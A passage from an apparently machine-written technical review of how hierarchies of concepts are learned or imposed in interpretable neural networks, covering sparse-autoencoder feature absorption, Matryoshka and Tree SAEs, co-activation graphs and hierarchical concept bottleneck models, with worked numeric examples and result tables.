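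Suppose a classifier with this tree receives a photograph of a cat on a windowsill, with a lot of sky behind it. At the root, the plane–bird branch gets 0.55 and the cat–dog branch gets 0.45. Plane and bird then get 0.5 each, while cat gets 0.95 and dog 0.05. The four classes end up with these probabilities:

- plane: 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275
- bird: 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275
- cat: 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.4275
- dog: 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225

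The answer is "cat", even though it lies on the less likely branch at the root. An ordinary decision tree follows only the more likely branch at each node, so it would have taken the plane–bird branch and couldn't have reached "cat". On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of pictures, one of the networks in the study reached 64.39% accuracy by choosing one branch at each node and 67.72% by multiplying probabilities along each path. Multiplying makes the explanation slightly harder to read, because the path to the answer may include an unlikely step, so a reader needs to see the probabilities as well as the path.

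This construction adds no weights to the network. The inner product of x with an average of vectors equals the average of the inner products, so a parent's score is the average score of the classes below it. Anyone with a trained classifier can therefore compute the tree from its ordinary outputs.

The tree's prediction can still differ from that of the classifier it came from. Suppose the classifier scores cat at 5, dog at 0, bird at 4.2 and plane at 3.8, and so predicts cat. In the tree, dog's low score pulls the average for the cat–dog parent down to 2.5, while the plane–bird parent averages 4, so the root gives plane–bird a probability of 0.82. The tree then predicts bird, with a probability of about 0.49, compared with 0.18 for cat.

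Such disagreements were common on the data sets with many classes. The first two columns of percentages below compare a standard network, ResNet18, with a tree built from its weights:

| Pictures | Network | Tree from the network's weights | Tree after training with a tree loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 94.97% | 94.38% | 94.82% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.92% | 61.93% | 77.09% |
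| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 64.13% | 45.51% | 64.23% |

The last column shows how Wan and colleagues closed the gap. They build the tree from a trained network and then train with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\mathrm{CE}(\text{network's probabilities, label}) + \omega\,\mathrm{CE}(\text{tree's probabilities, label}).$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The weight ω starts at zero and grows during training because, at first, the class vectors mean little and a tree loss would slow learning.

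With 100 classes, the tree taken from the finished weights lost 14 points of accuracy and recovered them only after further training had changed the weights to suit the tree. This weakens the claim that the tree simply describes the network. It may describe the final network well, but it isn't a faithful account of the network that Wan and colleagues started with. They also tried building the tree during training and updating it every ten epochs (passes through the data), which gave 76.04% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a little below the 77.09% from fully trained weights.

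Wan and colleagues found that trees built from the network's weights beat the alternatives they tried, including WordNet's tree. A conventional decision tree, which chooses splits by how well they separate the training labels, reached only 64.45% accuracy on CIFAR-100. They attribute this to overfitting. A hierarchy derived from the training data can therefore suit the network badly.

People still decide part of the hierarchy's structure. Clustering joins two groups at a time, so every parent has exactly two children and 100 classes always produce 99 parents, whether or not the network sorts things into pairs. The people who labelled the images chose the classes at the bottom, and the tree contains nothing more specific.

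### Feature splitting and feature absorption

A language model has no comparable list of classes to cluster, so researchers usually start from SAE features, which need no labels, and look for links among them. But the training that produces these features can damage the hierarchy researchers are looking for.

Feature splitting occurs when one feature in a small SAE becomes two or more narrower features in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that detect a word's first letter, using SAEs trained on Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. In one SAE they found a feature that fired on a lower-case "l" and another that fired on a capital "L", but no single feature for words starting with L. They don't consider this a problem in itself, since both features are easy to recognise. In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026)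 take splitting as a sign that the underlying structure is hierarchical. Splitting becomes a problem if the general feature disappears. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, where a punctuation feature splits into features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving no feature for punctuation in general.

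In feature absorption, the problem that TaxoSAE addresses, a general feature stays in the dictionary but fails to fire on some inputs it should cover, and a more specific feature fires instead. In one SAE that Chanin and colleagues studied, a feature for words starting with S fired on most such words but not on "short", where only a feature for that word fired. The language model could still name the first letter of "short", and the researchers found that the direction of the "short" feature contained a small component of "starts with S", about a fifth as large as in the general feature. Because the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". When they removed that component, switching off the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the letter.

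Someone who inspects only the words that activate the general feature will see that they all start with S and will have no reason to suspect that the feature misses others. Such unnoticed misses matter more if the feature is supposed to detect deception or bias.

A small calculation shows that sparsity causes absorption. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors, where p is the direction for "starts with S" and c is the direction for "short". The word "sand" produces the activation p, and "short" produces p + c. Suppose each column of the SAE's dictionary has length 1, and the loss adds λ times the total feature strength.

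- With one column for p and one for c, the SAE rebuilds "short" by firing both features at strength 1. The penalty is 2λ.
- With one column for p and another for (p + c)/√2, it rebuilds "short" by firing only the second feature, at strength √2. The penalty is about 1.41λ.

Both solutions reconstruct "sand" and "short" perfectly, so training favors the one with the lower sparsity penalty, in which the general feature does not activate on "short". Training similarly favors absorption in an SAE that keeps only the k strongest features, because absorption frees one of the k places for another feature.

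Chanin and colleagues tested absorption with artificial data that contained four known features, and an SAE with exactly four units. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, without changing how often feature 1 occurred. The unit for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the unit for feature 1 took on the combined direction of both features. The other two units were unaffected. A parent–child relation was therefore enough to cause absorption, even with clean data and a dictionary of the right size. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features.

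Absorption removes the most obvious evidence of a hierarchy, which is that parent and child features fire together. "Short" implies "starts with S", but counting joint activations won't reveal this if the two features never fire together. Their directions may still reveal it. In the artificial data, the child's dictionary column contained the parent's direction, and Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for such traces to recover hierarchies from ordinary SAEs.

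### Matryoshka SAEs

Another option is to change the training so that general features stay intact. Bussmann and colleagues do this with a Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. It arranges the dictionary in nested groups of increasing size. The version they trained on Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 features. The smallest group contains the first 2,048, the next contains the first 6,144, and the remaining groups end at 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Each group has to rebuild the input without help from features outside it:

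$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\| x - (W_{1:m} f_{1:m} + b) \big\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the list of group sizes, f₁:ₘ holds the strengths of the first m features, and W₁:ₘ holds their directions. The last term is a standard addition that discourages unused features.

In the example above, suppose the general feature, which represents p, is in the smallest group and the specific feature for "short" is outside it. If the general feature doesn't fire on "short", the smallest group reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the general feature fires at strength 1, only c is missing and the error falls to 1. Absorption now increases the error, so the general feature keeps firing and the specific one has to supply only the difference. The first 2,048 features also have to reconstruct all inputs, which favours broad concepts over rare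 ones.

Bussmann and colleagues compared ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 features had one that fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features also had a feature for "Lily", but its general feature still fired on the name. On Gemma, with an average of 40 active features, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for a comparable ordinary SAE. Its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

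A Matryoshka SAE protects against absorption only between groups of features. If "animal" and "mammal" are both among the first 2,048 features, every term in the loss includes both, and "mammal" can still absorb "animal". The SAE also orders features roughly from general to specific, but someone has to work out which feature is the parent of which.

### Drawing links from features that fire together

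Wittenmayer and colleagues find links by counting. They divide images into patches and run a Matryoshka SAE on a smoothed version of CLIP's activations for each patch. For every pair of features, they then calculate how much of the child's activity occurs on patches where the candidate parent is also active:

$$C(i,j) = \frac{\sum_{q \in Q_i \cap Q_j} s_j(q)}{\sum_{q \in Q_j} s_j(q)}.$$

Here s_j(q) is the strength of feature j on patch q, and Q_j is the set of patches where feature j is active. If C(i, j) reaches a chosen threshold, feature i becomes a parent of feature j.

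Suppose "sailboat" fires on four patches with strengths 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and "boat" is active on the first three. Then C is 9.5/10 = 0.95. A plain count would give 3/4, because it would weight the faint fourth activation as much as the others. In the other direction, suppose the strengths of "boat" add up to 60 over all patches, with 6 of that on patches where "sailboat" is active. Then C is 6/60 = 0.1. With a threshold of 0.9, "boat" becomes a parent of "sailboat" and not the reverse.

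Using patches instead of whole images avoids one kind of false link. Cows usually stand in fields, so over whole images "field" would be active nearly every time "cow" was, and could become its parent. On a patch that shows only part of a cow, "field" is less likely to be active. The remaining links still mix parts with kinds, because Wittenmayer and colleagues accept both. For example, "turtle" can have as children both "turtle shell", which is a part, and "leatherback turtle", which is a kind.

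Grandien and colleagues turn these links into a readable graph. Working from 500,000 images, they first discard features that fire on fewer than 20, since their percentages would be unreliable. They then connect pairs of features at a threshold of 0.9. Next, they remove isolated pieces whose top feature has fewer than five descendants. They also remove any feature whose children make up at least 5% of the dictionary, since such features are often active almost everywhere and mean little. Finally, they delete links that a longer path already implies. For example, if "birds" leads to "chicken" and "chicken" leads to "hen", they delete the direct link from "birds" to "hen". The result, like WordNet, is a directed acyclic graph rather than a tree.

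The graph depends heavily on how the SAE was trained. Grandien and colleagues also tried an SAE that uses matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time, each to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed, so similar features rarely fire together. The procedure found no links for this SAE on CLIP, even though it reconstructed the activations better than any other SAE they tested. So an empty graph doesn't show that CLIP has no hierarchy.

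The opposite error is a link between unrelated concepts. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) studied a feature in GPT-2 small that fires mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Judged by co-activation alone, one of its children was a feature for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature was active on those words, but only faintly. Wittenmayer and colleagues' formula weights the child's activation strength but not the parent's, so a faint parent activation counts as much as a strong one once it passes the cut-off for being active. Cao and colleagues also found a feature with no discernible meaning that fired on 20% of all tokens and so qualified as a parent of almost every other feature.

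They therefore add a second requirement, which uses directions as well as firing. For each candidate child, they train a simple classifier to recognise the inputs on which it fires, and take that classifier's weights as the true direction of the child's concept, d*. The score of a pair is

$$S(p,c) = \min\big(d^{*} \cdot d_c,\; d^{*} \cdot d_p\big),$$

where d_c and d_p are the dictionary columns of child and parent. The score is high only if both columns point towards the child's concept, so that both help to rebuild it. The time feature scores well as a parent of "Monday" and badly as a parent of the political feature.

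Choosing parents by direction alone would also produce errors. Another feature's column was even closer to the "Monday" direction than the time feature's was, but that feature fired on fragments such as "Mon" and "Poly", apparently as numerical prefixes. It shares some spelling with "Monday" but isn't a more general concept. Cao and colleagues therefore require a parent to be active when the child is and to have a direction that contributes to the child's.

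### Building the links into the SAE

Some designs make the links part of the SAE, so that nobody has to infer them later. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, attach a small SAE to every feature of a larger one. The large SAE holds the parents, and each small one holds the children of a single parent. The small SAE runs only when its parent fires:

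$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \Big( z_j d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\, \mathrm{SAE}_j\big(\Pi_j^{\text{down}} x\big) \Big).$$

For each of the k strongest parents (32 in the experiments), z_j is the strength and d_j is the direction. The matrix Π_j^down compresses the activations into a space of only four or eight dimensions, where the parent's small SAE selects one child, and Π_j^up converts the result back to the original size. A child can't fire without its parent. Only 32 of the small SAEs run on any input, so they add little computation. One version of the model has about 16,000 parents with 16 children each, or roughly a quarter of a million children.

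The SAE's design follows a finding by Park and colleagues about how language models represent categories. In their account, the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a second vector for what makes a corgi different from other dogs. Each general concept has its own low-dimensional space of these second vectors. If this is right, it supports the first assumption behind learned hierarchies, that the network contains a hierarchy. But the SAE can't confirm this, because it would arrange any model's activations in the same two levels.

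Muchane and colleagues trained the SAE on a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B, recorded as it processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. The loss includes a smaller term for the error the parents make on their own, so that parents carry meaning themselves instead of merely switching their children on. One parent fired on words about marriage, including the Hindi "shaadi", and its children covered divorce, engagement and marriage. Another represented the San Francisco Bay Area and had Stanford as a child. Divorce under marriage and Stanford under the Bay Area are not is-a links, just as "tennis racket" under "tennis" is not, but they are plausible groupings for a model that predicts text.

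Even if an SAE guarantees a link between two features, the parent isn't necessarily the more general one. When Grandien and colleagues trained this kind of SAE on images, the child features were usually no more specific than their parents.

Tree SAE, by Cao and colleagues, allows more than two levels and lets the number of children vary. Every feature below the top has an assigned parent at some higher level, and a gate sets its strength to zero unless that parent is active. As in a Matryoshka SAE, each level has to rebuild the input with help only from the levels above it:

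$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recons}}(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big\| \sum_{t=1}^{l} \hat{x}_t - x \Big\|_2^2,$$

where x̂_t is the contribution of level t. The gate ensures that the parent fires whenever the child does. The loss is meant to satisfy the second requirement, by pushing the parent's direction towards whatever it has to rebuild before its children can help. For a simplified case with one parent and one child, Cao and colleagues prove that an ordinary loss allows a parent unrelated to its child, while theirs doesn't. In a full-sized Tree SAE some such pairs remain, as they acknowledge.

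The assignment of children to parents starts out arbitrary, and training revises it. Every few thousand steps, the method moves child features that have stopped firing to parents with more error per child. A parent's error per child is C_p, the total error on the inputs where it fires, divided by its number of children, counting the one being placed. Suppose three parents have errors of 90, 50 and 20, and four children must be placed. The first child goes to the parent with 90. The second goes to the parent with 50, because the first parent's value is now 90/2 = 45. The third and fourth go to the first parent, at 45 and 30. The first parent ends up with three children, the second with one and the third with none.

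The number of children a feature gets therefore depends on the network's activations, but it reflects where the reconstruction is poor, not necessarily where a concept has many kinds. A vague feature that fires often but reconstructs little will also get children. Halfway through training, any features that still don't fire lose their assigned parent and can then fire on their own.

In a related approach, Luo and colleagues train a series of SAEs and the parent–child links between their features at the same time.

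### What the designers still choose

None of these methods takes the whole hierarchy from the network.

| Method | Obtained from the network | Chosen by the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-backed decision tree | Which classes belong together, and how far each lies from the root | The classes; two children per parent; the measure of similarity |
| Matryoshka SAE | What each feature responds to, and which group it falls in | Dictionary size; number and sizes of the groups |
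| Graph from co-activation | Links, depth and number of children | The SAE and the images; the threshold; the rules for pruning |
| Hierarchical SAE of Muchane and colleagues | What parents and children respond to | Two levels; number of parents; 16 or 64 children for each; one active child per parent |
| Tree SAE | What features respond to, and how many children each parent has | Number of levels; features per level; the rule for moving children |

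Some of these choices have little to do with the model under study. Grandien and colleagues gave the hierarchical SAE 361 parents, or general concepts, with 16 children each. They needed a total close to the 6,144 features in the other SAEs for a fair comparison, and this gave them 6,137. Cao and colleagues set the levels of their four-level tree at 1,536, 3,072, 9,216 and 10,752 features, all multiples of the width of GPT-2's activations.

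Supporters can reply that such settings limit the detail of the hierarchy without deciding its content. Nobody specified that CLIP's SAE should place billiards under "pool", and no choice of dictionary size implies that link. The reply is strongest for links drawn after training, where changing the threshold adds or removes links but doesn't change the activations behind them. It is weaker where the architecture fixes the number of children. If a parent must have exactly 16 children, a concept with three natural kinds still gets 16 places, and training may fill the rest with fragments or leave them unused. A "dog" feature with 16 places can't give each of 200 breeds its own, so most breeds have to share a place or be placed under another parent.

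## The case for fixing part of the hierarchy and learning the rest

Even when a hierarchy is learned, its designers make many of the choices, so some researchers make the most useful ones deliberately. People supply the concepts they can define and label, and the network learns what lies between or below them. The time labelling takes suggests which concepts people should supply. Someone sorting photographs of kitchens can quickly mark which ones contain vegetables, but marking every onion, carrot and courgette takes far longer, and nobody may know in advance which of those distinctions the network needs.

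*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) proposes a method of this kind called Concept Splitting. The method trains a network on coarse labels such as "contains vegetables", then searches the network's representation of vegetables for finer concepts such as "contains onions".

### Splitting a concept

The method starts from a concept embedding model, a variant of the concept bottleneck of Koh and colleagues. An ordinary bottleneck represents "contains vegetables" by a single number. A concept embedding model uses a vector, which has room for detail about which vegetables they are. For each concept, the network computes a positive vector ĉ⁺, a negative vector ĉ⁻ and a probability p̂ that the concept is present, and mixes them:

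$$\hat{c} = \hat{p}\,\hat{c}^{+} + (1-\hat{p})\,\hat{c}^{-}.$$

A linear layer then predicts the answer from the mixed vectors of all the concepts.

Suppose the task is to name the recipe whose ingredients are on the counter. Banana bread needs a banana, while a smoothie can use any fruit. A network that keeps some information about the banana in its "contains fruit" vector will predict the recipe better, even though its concept labels don't distinguish bananas from other fruit. Concept Splitting looks for this kind of information.

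Hill and colleagues run the trained network on the training pictures and divide each concept's vectors into two groups, according to whether the network gave the concept a probability above 0.5. They train one SAE on each group and treat every SAE feature as a candidate sub-concept, labelling a picture with the sub-concept if the feature fires on it. Features from the group above 0.5 are positive sub-concepts, which can be present only when the parent concept is. The rest are negative sub-concepts, which can be present only when the parent is absent. For example, "contains only baking ingredients" might be a negative sub-concept of "contains vegetables".

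Hill and colleagues then train a new network, a hierarchical concept embedding model (HiCEM), on the coarse labels and the discovered ones together. It calculates the parent's probability from its children:

$$\hat{p}^{+} \approx \max_j \hat{p}^{+}_j, \qquad \hat{p}^{-} \approx \max_j \hat{p}^{-}_j, \qquad \hat{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\hat{p}^{+} + 1 - \hat{p}^{-}\big).$$

If "onions" has a probability of 0.9, "carrots" 0.3 and the only negative sub-concept 0.2, then "contains vegetables" gets (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85.

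This rule assumes that the list of children is complete. Suppose a picture shows only a courgette, and the SAE found no courgette feature. With "onions" and "carrots" at 0.05 and the negative sub-concept at 0.1, the parent scores 0.475, and the network misses the vegetable. Training can fix this by raising "onions" on pictures of courgettes, but then the unit no longer represents onions.

### Testing the discovered sub-concepts

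To check what the method discovers, researchers need images whose finer concepts they already know. Hill and colleagues therefore built PseudoKitchens, a set of realistic kitchen scenes rendered in Blender, a 3D graphics program. It has five kitchen layouts, 29 ingredients and 10 recipes, and the network must predict the recipe. Because the program placed every ingredient, the labels are exact to the pixel, and they leave out ingredients hidden from the camera.

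Hill and colleagues withheld the finer labels from the first network and put them in a "concept bank". They then compared each discovered feature with the bank concepts that could belong under its parent. They matched each bank concept to the feature that predicted it best, provided that the area under the ROC curve (AUC) exceeded 0.7. They excluded unmatched features from both the evaluation and the HiCEM.

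| Data | Sub-concept AUC without discovered labels | Sub-concept AUC with discovered labels | Task accuracy, concept embedding model | Task accuracy, HiCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.86 | 0.93 | 92% | 92% |
| Shapes | 0.88 | 0.93 | 89% | 87% |
| Bird species | 0.81 | 0.85 | 76% | 74% |
| Animals | 0.73 | 0.88 | 98% | 98% |
| PseudoKitchens | 0.75 | 0.88 | 66% | 65% |

The discovered labels help on all five data sets, and the extra detail lowers accuracy by at most two points. But the AUCs cover only features that matched something people had anticipated, so they don't show what share of all the discovered features make sense. If the first network relied on a distinction that nobody had put in the bank, the HiCEM has no unit for it. The sub-concepts in these experiments came from the network but were kept only if they matched a list written by people, so the lower level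 of the hierarchy is only partly learned.

When Hill and colleagues trained an ordinary concept embedding model on the same discovered labels, it predicted the sub-concepts as accurately as the HiCEM on every data set, so the HiCEM's architecture doesn't explain that accuracy. The architecture matters more when an expert corrects a prediction. Correcting discovered sub-concepts helped the HiCEM more than the ordinary model on the bird and kitchen data sets. These corrections usually raised task accuracy, though some made no difference or slightly lowered it.

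If an expert confirms that a picture contains onions, the HiCEM sets "onions" to 1, marks the parent as present and sets every other positive sub-concept of that parent to 0. This suits digits, since a digit can't be both 6 and 7. But in a kitchen with both onions and carrots, confirming the onions wrongly sets "carrots" to 0. Corrections still helped on PseudoKitchens, but the rule limits how much an expert can tell the network about one picture.

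Hill and colleagues also tried clustering in place of SAEs. Clustering assigns each picture to exactly one group under a parent, so two sub-concepts of that parent can't occur together. It did better on the birds (0.90 against 0.85) and slightly worse on the kitchens (0.86 against 0.88). The designers therefore also choose whether sub-concepts of the same parent can occur together.

### What a sub-concept inherits from its parent

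A feature found under "contains vegetables" has fewer possible meanings than one from an SAE trained on a whole layer, because it concerns pictures in which the network detects vegetables. It could still stand for onions, a chopping board or a camera angle. In PseudoKitchens the bank shows which, but anyone who uses the method because they have only coarse labels won't have a bank. Hill and colleagues suggest naming the feature in the usual way, from the training pictures that activate it most strongly. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection without finer labels, they had CLIP choose the names and asked people whether the names fitted. Concept Splitting therefore saves labelling work but adds naming work, and Hill and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE may not find meaningful concepts.

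Errors in predicting a parent concept also carry over to its sub-concepts. The method divides pictures by whether the network predicted the parent, and it treats any picture marked "absent" as lacking every positive sub-concept. Suppose 1,000 training pictures contain onions and the network fails to detect vegetables in 100 of them. Those 100 are then treated as examples of kitchens without onions, even if the onions are clearly visible. Their vectors also go to the SAE used to find negative sub-concepts, which could then learn "onions" as a sub-concept that appears only when vegetables are absent.

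Mistakes in the human labels can spread the same way, because the network learns "vegetables" from them. If the labellers disagreed about whether a pepper counts, the network may class some peppers as vegetables and others not. On test pictures, the first network's AUC for the coarse concepts was at least 0.99 on three of the data sets, but 0.95 on the birds and 0.92 on the kitchens. The coarse concepts that the method starts from are therefore least reliable on two of the data sets where finer concepts would be most useful.

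### A second discovered level

*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) extends the method from "fruit" and "apple" to "red apple". It replaces the SAE with a two-level one inspired by Muchane and colleagues' design, with 4,096 parents and 512 children for each. That gives about two million candidates for the lowest level, from vectors of only 16 numbers. With so many candidates, some will match a bank concept by luck, so it matters that Hill and colleagues measured the AUCs on pictures not used in the matching.

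The new network, Deep-HiCEM, also calculates a parent's probability directly from the parent's own vectors, instead of taking it from the most likely child. It can therefore classify a courgette as a vegetable without having a unit for courgettes. However, the calculation no longer raises the probability of "apple" when "red apple" is likely.

For the test, Hill and colleagues made PseudoKitchens-2, which has five varieties of apple, five of potato and three of pepper. Some recipes use only certain varieties (apple crumble uses just one kind of apple). The mean AUC was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties, and on every run the method found a match for most of the varieties in the bank. Deep-HiCEM predicted the right recipe 58% of the time, compared with 57% for the two-level HiCEM, 59% for the concept embedding model and 63% for a network with no concepts.

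Corrections worked less well here, and correcting some of the discovered concepts lowered task accuracy, particularly on PseudoKitchens-2. Hill and colleagues suspect errors or biases in the discovered labels but leave the question to future work. Their explanation is plausible. Suppose the unit matched to "red apple" fires on most red apples and also on some oranges, and the last layer learns which recipes go with that mixture. If a tester then sets the unit to the true value for "red apple" on a picture of oranges, the last layer loses evidence it was using to predict the recipe, so the correction can lower accuracy.

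### Fixed concepts on a learned tree

Other researchers do the opposite. They fix the names of the concepts and learn how to arrange them. Each concept then has a readable name from the start, and the network's representations determine how the concepts are grouped.

Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, build a tree of classes and attach named concepts to its branching points. They average CLIP's vectors for the pictures in each class, cluster the averages into a tree, and prune the weakest splits. A language model then lists visual concepts for each class, such as "pointed ears". Each branching point considers the concepts listed for the classes below it and keeps those that best separate the classes. The probability of moving from node v to its child j is

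$$p_{v \to j}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(\tilde{z}\,\tilde{C}_v^{\top})\,W_v}{T_v}\right)_j.$$

Here z̃ is CLIP's vector for the picture, and the rows of C̃ᵥ are CLIP's vectors for the node's concepts, so their product scores the picture on each concept. Training sets the weights Wᵥ and a number Tᵥ that controls how strongly the node favors one branch over another. As in a neural-backed decision tree, the model multiplies the probabilities along each path, then applies a learned adjustment for each class. Here, though, a reader can see why the picture took a branch. In one example, a picture of a cat goes to the animal branch because of "facial markings" and "fur texture". "Pointed ears" and "whisker pads" then help separate it from frogs, birds and deer.

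Wang and Paschke compared their model with Labo, a flat bottleneck that selects from the same candidate concepts. "Concepts used" in this table is the average number of concepts that contribute to predicting each class:

| Data | Labo: accuracy | Labo: concepts used | Concept Flow Model: accuracy | Concept Flow Model: concepts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 58 | 91.6% | 7 |
| Bird species | 65.1% | 358 | 65.7% | 109 |
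| TinyImageNet | 69.9% | 369 | 70.8% | 92 |

The explanations are much shorter at about the same accuracy. Wang and Paschke also expect the tree to reduce leakage, in which a concept score carries information that its name doesn't mention. An explanation with 109 concepts is still a lot to read, though, and the tree for the birds is shallow. It has four branching points for 200 species, with about 51 branches at each on average, so much of the sorting still requires choosing among many branches at once.

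Another comparison by Wang and Paschke separates the tree's effect on accuracy from that of the named concepts. They removed the concepts and let every branching point use CLIP's image vector directly. Accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.8% to 72.1% on the birds, within 0.3 points of a classifier with neither tree nor concepts. The learned links therefore reduced accuracy very little, while the fixed concept vocabulary reduced it by more than six points on the birds.

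Even when the concepts are fixed, the groups still need names. Wang and Paschke give a language model the classes below each branching point and ask it for a label. In one of their examples, a picture of a belted kingfisher passes through a node labelled "Songbirds & Passerines" on the way to its species, although kingfishers are neither. The label misleads a reader much as the WordNet name "avifaunal" did for the parent of bird and deer. Their model also gave the picture a high score for "orange streaks", although the picture doesn't show any.

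### Grouping the concepts themselves

Concept Flow Models arrange the classes in a hierarchy but leave the concepts at each branching point in a flat list. In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) group the concepts instead, because CLIP's scores for related concepts rise and fall together. For example, "tail" gets a high score even on a photograph that shows only a cat's face. Their network merges such concepts into eight nodes rather than trying to separate them, and predicts the class from those nodes.

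Each node combines the concept scores u₁, …, uₚ, which run from 0 to 1, by a formula called a 2-additive Choquet integral:

$$\mathcal{C}(u) = \sum_j a_j u_j + \sum_{j<l} \big( b_{jl} \min(u_j, u_l) + c_{jl} \max(u_j, u_l) \big).$$

The weights a, b and c can't be negative, and they add up to 1. The minimum is high only if both concepts score highly, and the maximum is high if either does. For example, a node with two concepts, "hair" at 0.8 and "muzzle" at 0.6, might have weights of 0.2 for hair alone, 0.3 for muzzle alone, 0.4 for the minimum and 0.1 for the maximum. Its value is then 0.16 + 0.18 + 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.66. A concept's share in the node is its own weight plus half the minimum and maximum weights of every pair it belongs to, so hair has 0.45 and muzzle 0.55.

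The network learns which concepts go together without being given the groups. Kazmierczak and colleagues tracked each concept's share of a node during training on everyday scenes. One concept's share grew quickly ("train" in one node, "frisbee" in another), then the shares of related concepts grew too, and those of unrelated concepts dropped to zero. On pictures of cats, dogs and cars, one node collected "ear", "muzzle" and "torso", and another "bodywork", "license plate" and "engine". The nodes have no names, only word clouds with each word sized by its share. A reader could reasonably call the first node "animal", but its members are parts that appear together, so the links are not is-a links.

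The fixed names make it possible to remove a concept after training. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, where the background of a picture misleadingly suggests the kind of bird. Setting the weights of the background concepts to zero raised accuracy on the group of pictures the model classified worst from 47% to 68%, though this figure varied by about 10 points between runs. Someone has to identify the misleading concepts, which is much easier with a list of words than with numbered features.

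The design has several limitations. The number of weights in each node is the square of the number of concepts, which comes to 51,076 for the 226 concepts in the bird data. Eight nodes are also too few for 200 species, and accuracy on the bird data was only 34%, about the same as the best competing method. Because all the weights are positive or zero, an explanation can cite only concepts that are present, so it can't use the absence of ears as evidence that a picture shows a car.

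### Two named levels without links between their concepts

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* presents HIL-CBM, which has named concepts at two levels but no stated links between the two levels. For ImageNet, the language model GPT-4 sorts the 1,000 classes into 61 broader ones, so "Tibetan mastiff" falls under "dog". It then writes one list of concepts for the broad classes and another for the specific classes. Separate parts of the network predict the broad class from the first list and the specific class from the second.

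Two extra terms in the loss encourage the levels to agree. One pushes both sets of concepts to respond to the same regions of the picture, and the other penalizes contradictory pairs of classes, such as "cat" with "golden retriever". On ImageNet, HIL-CBM identified the specific class 75.5% of the time, against 72.0% for an earlier flat system. Giving the flat system as many concepts as HIL-CBM raised its accuracy only to 72.1%, which the paper presents as evidence that the gain comes from the hierarchy. But HIL-CBM without the two extra terms also scored 72.0%, so having two levels improved accuracy on ImageNet only when training encouraged them to agree.

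HIL-CBM's specific class belonged to the broad class it chose on 84.4% of ImageNet pictures, up from 80.8% without the penalty for contradictory classes. On the rest, roughly one picture in six, the two levels of the explanation contradict each other. A user who notices can correct the broad class to "dog", for example, and the model will then choose only among dog breeds.

### Language models with supervised and discovered concepts

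Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, is the largest model built on a mixture of this kind. According to Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model divides its internal vectors into three parts. One contains about 33,000 concepts learned from labels, another contains about 100,000 concepts learned without labels, and the third, called the residual, holds whatever remains. The concepts' contributions are added together in the score of each possible next token, so a user can calculate how much any concept contributed and increase or decrease that amount.

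On text held out from training, over 84% of the contribution to each token came through concepts, and the rest came through the residual. When Guide Labs removed the residual, performance on several benchmarks changed only slightly. These results support the view that predictions depend mostly on concepts, but they don't quite justify the claim in Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that the design "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", since the model can still use the residual.

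The 84% also combines labelled and discovered concepts, and people fixed the meanings of only the labelled ones in advance. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains that the company identifies a discovered concept afterwards, by finding the words its vector promotes most. Steerling-8B's discovered concepts are not grouped under the labelled ones, so they have no parent to narrow down what they could mean, whereas an unnamed feature in a HiCEM at least belongs to a parent such as "vegetables".

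A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the labelled concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The additive design addresses part of this objection, because changing a concept's activation must change the token scores. Guide Labs has also published a few examples in which an intervention removed an unwanted concept from the output. But a unit can affect the output and still carry information that its label doesn't describe, and Steerling-8B's AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text doesn't rule this out.

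## What a fixed ontology leaves out, and where the missing information goes

The concepts people choose in advance rarely contain everything a task requires, which is the main reason units carry information that their labels don't describe. A model restricted to those concepts loses accuracy, so training favours any solution that restores the missing information.

### The accuracy ceiling

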